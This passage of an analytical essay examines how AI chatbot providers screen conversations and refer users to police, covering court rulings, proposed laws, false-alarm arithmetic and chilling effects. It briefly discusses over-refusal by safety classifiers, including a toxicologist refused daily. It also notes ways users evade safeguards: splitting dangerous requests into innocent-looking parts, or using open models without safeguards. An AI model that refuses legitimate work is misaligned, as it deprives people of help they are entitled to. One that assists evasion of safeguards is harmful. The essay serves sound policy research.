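The Supreme Court has since weakened that objection. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026), police looking for a man who had taken $195,000 from a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones that had been nearby. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Court ruled six to three that this was a search, even though users had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone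 users do". Justice Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the records. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes that the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

That open question matters for what Christakis calls reverse-prompt warrants, in which police ask a provider to identify everyone who entered a particular prompt. After *Chatrie*, a court would probably treat this as a search, but a judge might still approve it. The digital rights group EFF argues that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs, and that demands covering everyone who typed a phrase often fail because they name no suspect.

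None of these decisions restricts a provider's voluntary referrals. As protection against police demands grows stronger, those referrals become more valuable to the police, and officials have more reason to encourage them.

### Bills on chatbot reporting

After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government came under pressure to make AI companies report dangerous users to the police, but chose not to. *Bill C-34*, introduced in the House of Commons in June 2026, would instead create a regulator to advise companies on when they *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The advice would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, and the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 would probably have met it.

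Chatbot companies covered by the bill would have to publish any criteria they use for notifying the police, along with the number of reports and the agencies that received them. They would describe the circumstances of the reports only to the regulator, and would be forbidden to publish anything else about the reports that could harm a criminal investigation. The government would have to begin reviewing the law within three years of the review provision taking effect, and then recommend whether to make reporting compulsory.

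If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the bill requires the chatbot to break off immediately and direct him to a crisis service where he can talk to a person. Software cannot comply without checking what users write, so the bill in effect requires screening, even though it does not require companies to search for harmful content. Nobody at the company has to read the conversation, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the police.

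The law professor Michael Geist, in *Everything All At Once* (2026), supports this approach to police referrals. He argues that compulsory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also cautions against starting with a reporting duty, because it raises constitutional and privacy concerns. Favoring transparency makes sense while so little is known about existing referrals. But a company could publish a poor standard and keep following it, since neither publication nor the regulator's advice would force it to change.

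British Columbia's attorney general thought the bill fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that in September she asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI accountable. That month, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34.

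The bill will take time to have any effect. Geist reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that committee hearings were due to start in the week of November 16. One member of Parliament cited government estimates that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue rules or guidance.

American states have concentrated on helping users in crisis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyzes a bill that would require operators of companion chatbots, which can include ChatGPT, to monitor for credible statements of intent to harm oneself or others. After a first statement, the chatbot would show a warning and crisis contacts. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop answering until a human moderator had read the statement in context and recorded a decision. The company could notify the authorities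 but would not have to. The Oregon Legislature has enacted a milder law, *Relating to artificial intelligence companions*. Florida's attorney general wants companies to pay fines and compensate victims when their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

| Measure | Trigger | Who learns of it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
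| Canada, Bill C-34 | Grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | The RCMP, if the company follows the regulator's advice | Before a House of Commons committee, November 2026 |
| California, AB 1988 | Two credible statements of intent to harm oneself or others within 72 hours | A moderator at the company; the authorities only if it chooses | Before an Assembly committee, April 2026 |
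| Oregon, SB 1546 | The company refers a user to suicide or self-harm resources | The public, through a yearly report on such referrals | Signed March 31, 2026 |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | A chatbot takes part in a crime | No reporting duty described | Proposal |

None of these measures would require a company to report a dangerous user to the police. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the year's American bills under six headings, such as harm prevention and data protection. Reporting to the police is not one of the six, though a bill listed under another heading could still require it.

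The California bill shows how hard it is to keep monitoring separate from policing. It would require companies to look for threats but let them choose whether to report what they found. A defendant could cite *Skinner* to argue that the company had searched on the state's behalf. California could answer that the monitoring is meant to get people help, an argument that would be more convincing if companies rarely reported what they found to the police.

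Prosecutors are asking for more referrals. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on December 3 a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. According to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026), district attorneys want companies to have people review high-risk conversations and to make emergency referrals "when warranted". The letter creates no legal duty, and providers that were already screening can show they had their own reasons for it. But if a company started screening because prosecutors asked, a defendant could argue more strongly that it was acting on the prosecutors' behalf.

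## What screening costs legitimate users: privacy, wrong reports and self-censorship

Nearly all the users whose conversations an AI company screens are planning no crime, but screening can still harm them. A stranger may read what they wrote, the company may mistakenly report them to the police, or they may stop asking legitimate questions.

These harms affect different people. A nurse whose question about insulin overdoses triggers a flag may never learn that someone read it. A woman who decides not to ask a chatbot how to get abortion pills keeps her question private but goes without the answer. EFF says that people who lack privacy might not ask that question, or how to stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship.

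### Being read

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), a third of AI users said they tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Only 25 percent of respondents knew that the police could subpoena AI chats, and 43 percent were unaware of six basic facts about how companies store, review or disclose them. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such results, but most people probably don't know these things. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that only Google's Gemini prominently warns users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

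Flagging a conversation can also lead a company to keep it longer. According to IAPP, a company may keep a reviewed chat for up to three years after the user deletes it. One provider may keep flagged conversations for two years and the scores its safety software gave them for seven years. So the company might keep the nurse's question about insulin longer than anything else she typed that month, even if the reviewer dismissed it in seconds. Throughout that time, a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it.

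Some of the people a reviewer reads about have never used the chatbot. Cheon and colleagues point out that users write about other people, who then become subjects of the information too. If a woman asks how to calm a brother who keeps talking about killing his boss, the reviewer learns about the brother's troubles, even though the brother never agreed to any terms of service.

How much this matters depends partly on who reads the conversation. A reviewer who handles hundreds of cases and will never meet the user is less threatening than an employer or a former husband. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Tran and others in which users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. During review, a provider could hide the account holder's name until a reviewer decided the case might need a referral.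 The reviewer could still follow the account's behavior over time. Hiding the name would not help users who name themselves in the conversation, as many people do when they ask for help with a letter or a résumé.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI reported in September 2026, and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. Suppose also that software checks everyone's conversations, catching 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. All these figures except the number of users are illustrative.

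The software flags about 119 planners and 1.2 million other people, so roughly one flag in 10,000 is correct. Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they report 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the others, they report about 107 planners and 12,000 harmless users. Precision, the share of reported users who posed the suspected danger, is still under 1 percent, even though both the software and the reviewers seem very accurate.

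The reason is that planners are so rare. If *p* is the share of users who are planning an attack, *s* the share of planners whom the software catches, and *f* the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the precision is close to *s* times *p*/*f*. In the example, *p*/*f* is 1 in 10 million divided by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Software that caught every planner would find one more person and barely change the precision. To improve it substantially, the company has to flag fewer harmless people.

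It would also need to do so for practical reasons. If each review took five minutes, each week's flags would keep 2,500 people busy full-time. If the software's mistakes fell on users at random, it would falsely flag about 5 percent of them, or some 60 million people, at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same nurses, crime novelists and security researchers repeatedly. Fewer people would then be falsely flagged, but reviewers would read a great deal of what those people wrote.

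Stricter review helps harmless users but misses more planners. The next table uses the same flags and varies only which ones the reviewers keep.

| What reviewers keep | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Precision | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of planners, 1% of others | 107 | 12,000 | 0.9% | 13 |
| 70% of planners, 0.1% of others | 83 | 1,200 | 6.5% | 37 |
| 50% of planners, 0.01% of others | 59 | 120 | 33% | 61 |

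The strictest review reports almost 12,000 fewer harmless people to the police than the loosest, but it misses 48 more planners. A report prevents an attack only if the police act on it effectively, and officers who receive 12,000 reports can't look into each of them properly. This weakens the case for the loosest review, which some readers will prefer because each planner might kill several people.

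How many mistaken reports are acceptable also depends on what the police do. If an officer phones, asks a few questions and closes the file, a society might accept many mistaken reports for each attack it prevents. The court in *Tarasoff* accepted some unnecessary warnings on similar grounds. If armed officers arrive at night, or the user spends weeks in custody as the Brazilian farmer did, a precision of 1 percent is very hard to defend. The provider decides whether to report but has little say over how the police respond.

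The example treats all flagged conversations alike, but a user who names a victim, describes a gun he owns and says he will use it tonight is far more likely to be dangerous than the average flagged user, and a competent reviewer can tell. This is the best reason to let providers report at all. Even if few flagged users are dangerous, the case against some of them can be very strong. The example's arithmetic is a reason not to report the rest, whose messages are only somewhat alarming.

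It also helps explain why the crime-fraud exception can work tolerably well on modest evidence. By the time a judge considers a conversation, an opponent has usually singled out one client and given some reason to suspect him. Suppose that one in three such clients had used the lawyer for a fraud. A test with the same error rates as the software in the example would then be right about 99.8 percent of the clients it identified. If the same test were applied to all chatbot users, it would be wrong about roughly 9,999 of every 10,000 users it identified. A provider that borrowed a court's standard of proof therefore could not assume that a flag gave it the grounds for suspicion that a court starts with. It would have to review each conversation and then apply the standard.

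### What the number of referrals can reveal

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in a quarter, so it can't be reporting thousands of harmless users, as the reviewers in the first row of the table do. Even if 200 referrals had all been mistakes, OpenAI would have wrongly reported about one in six million weekly users. An ordinary person is therefore very unlikely to be wrongly reported, though the consequences can be severe.

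The total of 200 referrals doesn't show how many were right. If only 120 ChatGPT users were planning attacks that quarter, at least 80 of the referrals were mistaken, however good the reviewers were. If 1,200 were, every referral could have been correct and OpenAI would still have missed 1,000 people. The total is also almost no guide to how many people's conversations the reviewers read, because nobody outside the company knows how many flags they dismissed.

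Even OpenAI would struggle to work out what share of its reports to police identify real threats. If police visit a man who wrote about shooting his manager, and he never shoots anyone, the visit may have stopped him or he may never have meant it. An arrest doesn't show that he meant it, because prosecutors can charge someone for the message alone, as in the Florida case. It would help more to know whether officers found a weapon, a list of targets or other preparations, but the police would have to tell OpenAI, and they may have no reason to.

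Missed attackers are even harder to count, since a company usually discovers them only after an attack, when a name becomes public. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account that way. It could look for others by having a second team reread a random sample of dismissed flags. But in the example above, reviewers using the loosest standard dismiss flags on 1.2 million people, only about 12 of whom are planners. A sample of 10,000 would probably include none of them, so the check would be much better at finding careless reviewing than at finding attackers.

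### Errors in comparable systems

Christakis writes that the error rates of AI companies' referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. More is public about older reporting systems. The largest of these is the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people who work with the system, including police officers, company staff, prosecutors and defense lawyers.

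The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023. It considered only 49 percent of the previous year's reports actionable. The others either lacked information that the police needed or concerned viral images that many people had already reported. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5 to 7.6 percent. One officer estimated that 3.8 percent of the reports in his state had led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed.

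These percentages do not measure the share of reports that are accurate. An accurate report may lead to no arrest because the police lack time to pursue it or because several reports concern one offender. Many users also share illegal images out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. A company that reports these users has identified the image correctly, even though they mean no harm to any child.

Grossman and colleagues consider the system enormously valuable but found that its main problem is telling reports apart. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image. When officers investigate, one leads nowhere and the other reveals that the uploader is abusing a child, though nothing in the reports distinguished them. Threats typed to a chatbot would be harder to sort, because the image is illegal in itself, whereas an angry message may be lawful and officers would have to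 guess what its author will do.

More reports can therefore delay the police in reaching the people they most need to reach. One interviewee told Grossman and colleagues that a platform can detect and report a user in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter are far below this volume, but liability for failing to report could increase the number.

A legal problem makes the reports hard to improve. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the center is a governmental entity or agent. The center is therefore reluctant even to write down what makes a good report, because courts might then treat the companies' searches as the government's. A central body that received reports from AI companies could face the same problem if American courts regarded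 it as part of the government.

In 2024, the American center passed 205,728 reports to Germany's federal police, who considered 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law, according to a Bundestag document. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that, according to the head of the federal police, his office ultimately forwarded about 16,000 cases to the authorities in the German states. Differences between American and German law explain some of this drop, and several reports may have been combined into one case. Still, people in Germany became the subject of a police file because a company had followed another country's rules. AI companies would create the same problem if they reported users worldwide under one standard.

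Banks have a similar ratio of alarms to useful reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because the group wants lighter duties for its members and investigators can search the reports without contacting a bank. But bank staff apparently dismissed about 24 of every 25 alerts without reporting a customer, which gives some idea of how many people a company has to examine to find the few it reports.

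School monitoring software is closer to chatbot screening because it checks what people type. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. That is still far more accurate than one correct flag in 10,000, mostly because the program looks for much more common problems, such as self-harm and bullying. A program that screened the same students only for planned massacres would probably produce nothing but false alarms.

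Anthropic has published some measurements of software that checks chatbot conversations, but not of its referrals. In early 2025 it tested classifiers that stop Claude from helping with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. They raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.1 percent error rate assumed in the example above. A newer version, from January 2026, had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. So detection is improving quickly, and 0.1 percent is a realistic order of magnitude. However, these classifiers recognize dangerous technical content, which is probably easier than recognizing a sincere threat, and a user they wrongly flag loses only an answer.

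### Holding back

Users who fear exposure may stop asking lawful questions, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This is hard to measure because researchers have to count what people did not write. The best-known attempts rely on a sudden change in public knowledge in June 2013, when newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data from Google, Facebook and other companies.

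In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor media. The articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterward.

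People might have been reading Wikipedia less anyway, so Penney also fitted a statistical model that allowed for the trend before June 2013. With the first version, he estimated an immediate drop of about 995,000 monthly views, more than 30 percent of the total for May. Further analysis also suggested a lasting decline. He had no true control group, because the revelations could have affected everyone, but he compared the results with views of other security-related articles and of Wikipedia's most popular articles.

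The estimate of the immediate drop may be too large. Public interest in terrorism probably rose after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and then faded, regardless of what the NSA was doing. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5, which is below the midpoint and fits a modest effect better than a dramatic one.

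Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries during 2013. Some terms came from the same government list, some were personally embarrassing, and some were among the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term on measures such as how likely it was to get someone in trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated most likely to do so fell by roughly 10 percent after the revelations. Comparing them with the popular searches makes this result more convincing than a simple before-and-after count, although Google publishes only a relative index, not the number of searches.

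Marthews and Tucker also found that people outside the United States searched less for personally sensitive terms, most of which were of no obvious interest to the US government. If people avoid subjects that don't interest whoever is monitoring them, a provider that reports only planned violence may still discourage questions about illness or sex.

Almost everyone who stopped reading about dirty bombs was harmless, for the same reason that almost every flag in the example is false. Each of them probably lost little. But an encyclopedia's readers include students, journalists and voters trying to follow the news, so a 10 or 20 percent fall in readership is a real loss of public knowledge if it lasts.

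### From state surveillance to chatbots

Both studies concern a state that secretly collected data on a huge scale. An AI company screens its own service, usually discloses this, and passes very few conversations to the police. Someone who trusts the company and distrusts the government might self-censor less.

The effect could also be larger for chatbots than for search, because a conversation may contain the user's reasons, fears and name, while a search consists of only a few words, and because a referral can bring police to the user's door. Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) gives the example of a driver who panics at the sight of a parked police car but may ignore a mass surveillance program, because the car is a much stronger sign that the government is interested in him. Chatbot screening is general, like the NSA's program, but every reported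 arrest shows users that it can lead police to an individual.

The studies of 2013 measured reactions to news of surveillance. The NSA had been collecting data from some of these companies for years without changing the behavior of people who didn't know about it. Likewise, there may be little self-censorship among chatbot users now because few know that staff can read their conversations. A provider could keep self-censorship low by saying little about its screening, but users would then confide in it with a false impression of their privacy. Publicity about referrals will probably increase self-censorship for a while, even if the companies' practices stay the same.

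Research so far suggests that most chatbot users don't hold back. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports that almost all participants shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, and the precautions that others took often limited what they could use the chatbot for.

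People behave differently when a warning appears as they type. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a simulated version of ChatGPT whose privacy notice panel encouraged users to remove sensitive details, make them vaguer or replace them with false ones. Someone asking about a rash or a contract gets a worse answer when the details are vaguer. False details would also make a reviewer's job harder, since he could not tell them from real ones.

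In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) recalls one of his own studies. People who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media posted less often, expressed fewer emotions or tried to use more "appropriate" language. He expects chatbot users to react similarly. That is plausible, but people write social media posts for an audience and may already be used to adjusting them.

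None of this work isolates the fear of a police referral. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans imagined situations to learn how privacy controls affect their willingness to confide in chatbots, a question the researchers call understudied. The controls include switches for memory and for training on conversations, neither of which stops a provider from reporting a user. Providers could study the effect of that fear themselves. For example, Anthropic could compare how often people asked Claude about sensitive but lawful subjects before and after news of the Florida arrest in September 2026, without publishing anyone's conversation.

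People in distress may have the most to lose from screening. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that patients who fear coercive treatment sometimes hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians, and they recommend that providers send users at risk of self-harm to crisis services rather than the police. Someone with violent thoughts he doesn't want to act on has similar reasons to keep quiet. Edwards' estimate that duties to warn increased homicides is disputed, but it illustrates how silence can be dangerous. Screening also can't detect a risk that users are too afraid to mention.

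### Narrow criteria, graduated responses and verified access

Defenders of screening can accept that it causes all three harms and propose ways to reduce them. Narrow, published criteria for referral, such as those of Cheon and colleagues, would do the most to prevent wrong reports. A reviewer who must find facts about the target, means or timing before referring a user will clear far more harmless users than one who relies on a general impression, but will also miss people who are planning crimes and reveal little, as the stricter rows of the table illustrate.

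Published criteria for referral might also reassure users who hold back because they think the threshold is much lower than it is. A woman who knew that a provider reported only serious danger to other people would have less reason to avoid asking about abortion pills. But the criteria would not keep conversations from being read, because the software has to flag a conversation and someone has to read it before anyone can apply them.

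Graduated responses address that problem by matching what the company does to how sure it is. Even if only one flag in 10,000 is correct, a flag can justify a response that barely burdens the user, such as a refusal or the number of a crisis line, which software can deliver without human review. A person might read the conversation only if the signs persisted or grew more specific, and the company might call the police only after that. The nurse would get no answer, or a more cautious one, but she would keep her privacy.

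Waiting for a pattern doesn't work when a man announces tonight's shooting in a single message, so a provider would still have to send some messages straight to a reviewer. Repeated refusals also harm legitimate users, even when nobody reads or reports what they write. A toxicologist whose chatbot refuses her questions every day has lost a useful tool.

Verified access is meant for legitimate users whose questions may look dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from the fact that the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. For example, a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask which features of a virus human antibodies recognize. Current safety systems have to infer users' purposes from what they write, but users can lie or split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts.

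Wybitul would have software sort the chatbot's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and check whether the user had the credentials for that category. Most conversations would require no credentials. For high-risk subjects, an outside organization would confirm that the user belonged to a recognized institution. If the software placed an answer in a risk category with high confidence, an unverified user would get a refusal and an explanation of the verification required. In borderline cases, the chatbot would answer, but the company would log more and review the answer afterward. Verified users would get their answers, with background logging for audits.

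Verified access could be a large improvement for a virologist, since her questions would no longer look suspicious. She would give up some privacy, because she has to identify herself and the company logs what she does. Wybitul acknowledges privacy concerns, unequal access and false positives. Independent security researchers, hobbyists and scientists at little-known institutions might fail the check through no fault of their own. Checking someone's credentials also does little to show whether they are angry enough to hurt someone. Verified access is therefore suited to weapons and cyber misuse, where the answer itself is dangerous, but is almost no use against the threats that make up the best-known referrals.

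### Moving to services that nobody screens

Users who object to screening can, with a suitable computer, download an open model and run it at home, where no company checks the conversation. Saha recommends such private systems for ordinary users, who could then think aloud without being monitored. The systems would work equally well for someone planning an attack, who could also avoid the provider's refusals by choosing a model without strong safeguards.

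Marthews and Tucker provide rare evidence on how many people switch to more private services when they learn of surveillance. After the 2013 revelations, daily users of Tor, which hides people's identity online, rose from under one million to over five million before settling at two to three million. Even at its peak, Tor traffic was about one five-hundredth of Google's daily search volume. The search engine DuckDuckGo also grew, but by the end of 2013 it had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic. So most people kept using Google, and some of them apparently searched for fewer things.

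The users who leave may not be typical. People who plan carefully have the strongest reason to leave, along with journalists, activists and others who value privacy. If half of the 120 planners in the earlier example left and hardly anyone else did, the loosest review would report about 53 planners and still 12,000 harmless users, which halves the precision. Screening would still catch impulsive people who don't think about who might read their words. That has value because impulsive people also kill, but the loss of careful planners weakens the case for screening as a defense against patient and skilled attackers, such as someone building a biological weapon.

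Switching to a chatbot that its provider can't read used to mean giving up a convenient product. Meta now offers such a chatbot as a mode in WhatsApp, which people already use. Christakis calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise". Meta also can't easily hand the conversations over in a lawsuit or lose them to hackers.

In this mode, nobody at Meta can read the conversation, so nobody can wrongly report the user, and someone who understands the design has much less reason to hold back. But Meta can't warn anyone either. Christakis notes that this reopens the debate about encryption in a new setting, because the provider is itself a party to the conversation. An encrypted messaging company only carries the messages of two people planning a murder, but if a man plans one with Meta AI, Meta's own product is answering him.

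For the same reason, a chatbot whose conversations the provider can't read can still do more to prevent harm than an encrypted messaging app. The model still has to process the user's words, so Meta could train it to refuse dangerous requests, urge the user to call a crisis line or end the conversation. Most of the graduated responses don't require a person to read the conversation. But Meta could not call the police about a man who already has a gun and doesn't need the chatbot's help.

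The law already accepts a similar loss with lawyers. Nobody screens the conversations in their offices, and some clients surely plan crimes there that no one discovers in time. But a lawyer who hears that a client will kill someone can decide to warn the police, as Purcell did. If nobody can read a chatbot's conversations, no person can make that decision.

A company could let software inside the sealed system send out an alert when it detected an imminent attack. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2021 warning by security researchers that a related idea, scanning people's own devices for child abuse images, creates serious security and privacy risks. The alert would also make false alarms about rare dangers harder to manage, because the software would have to decide alone which conversations to open. If it made one mistake per thousand users, it would open more than a million harmless conversations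 before a reviewer could dismiss any of them.
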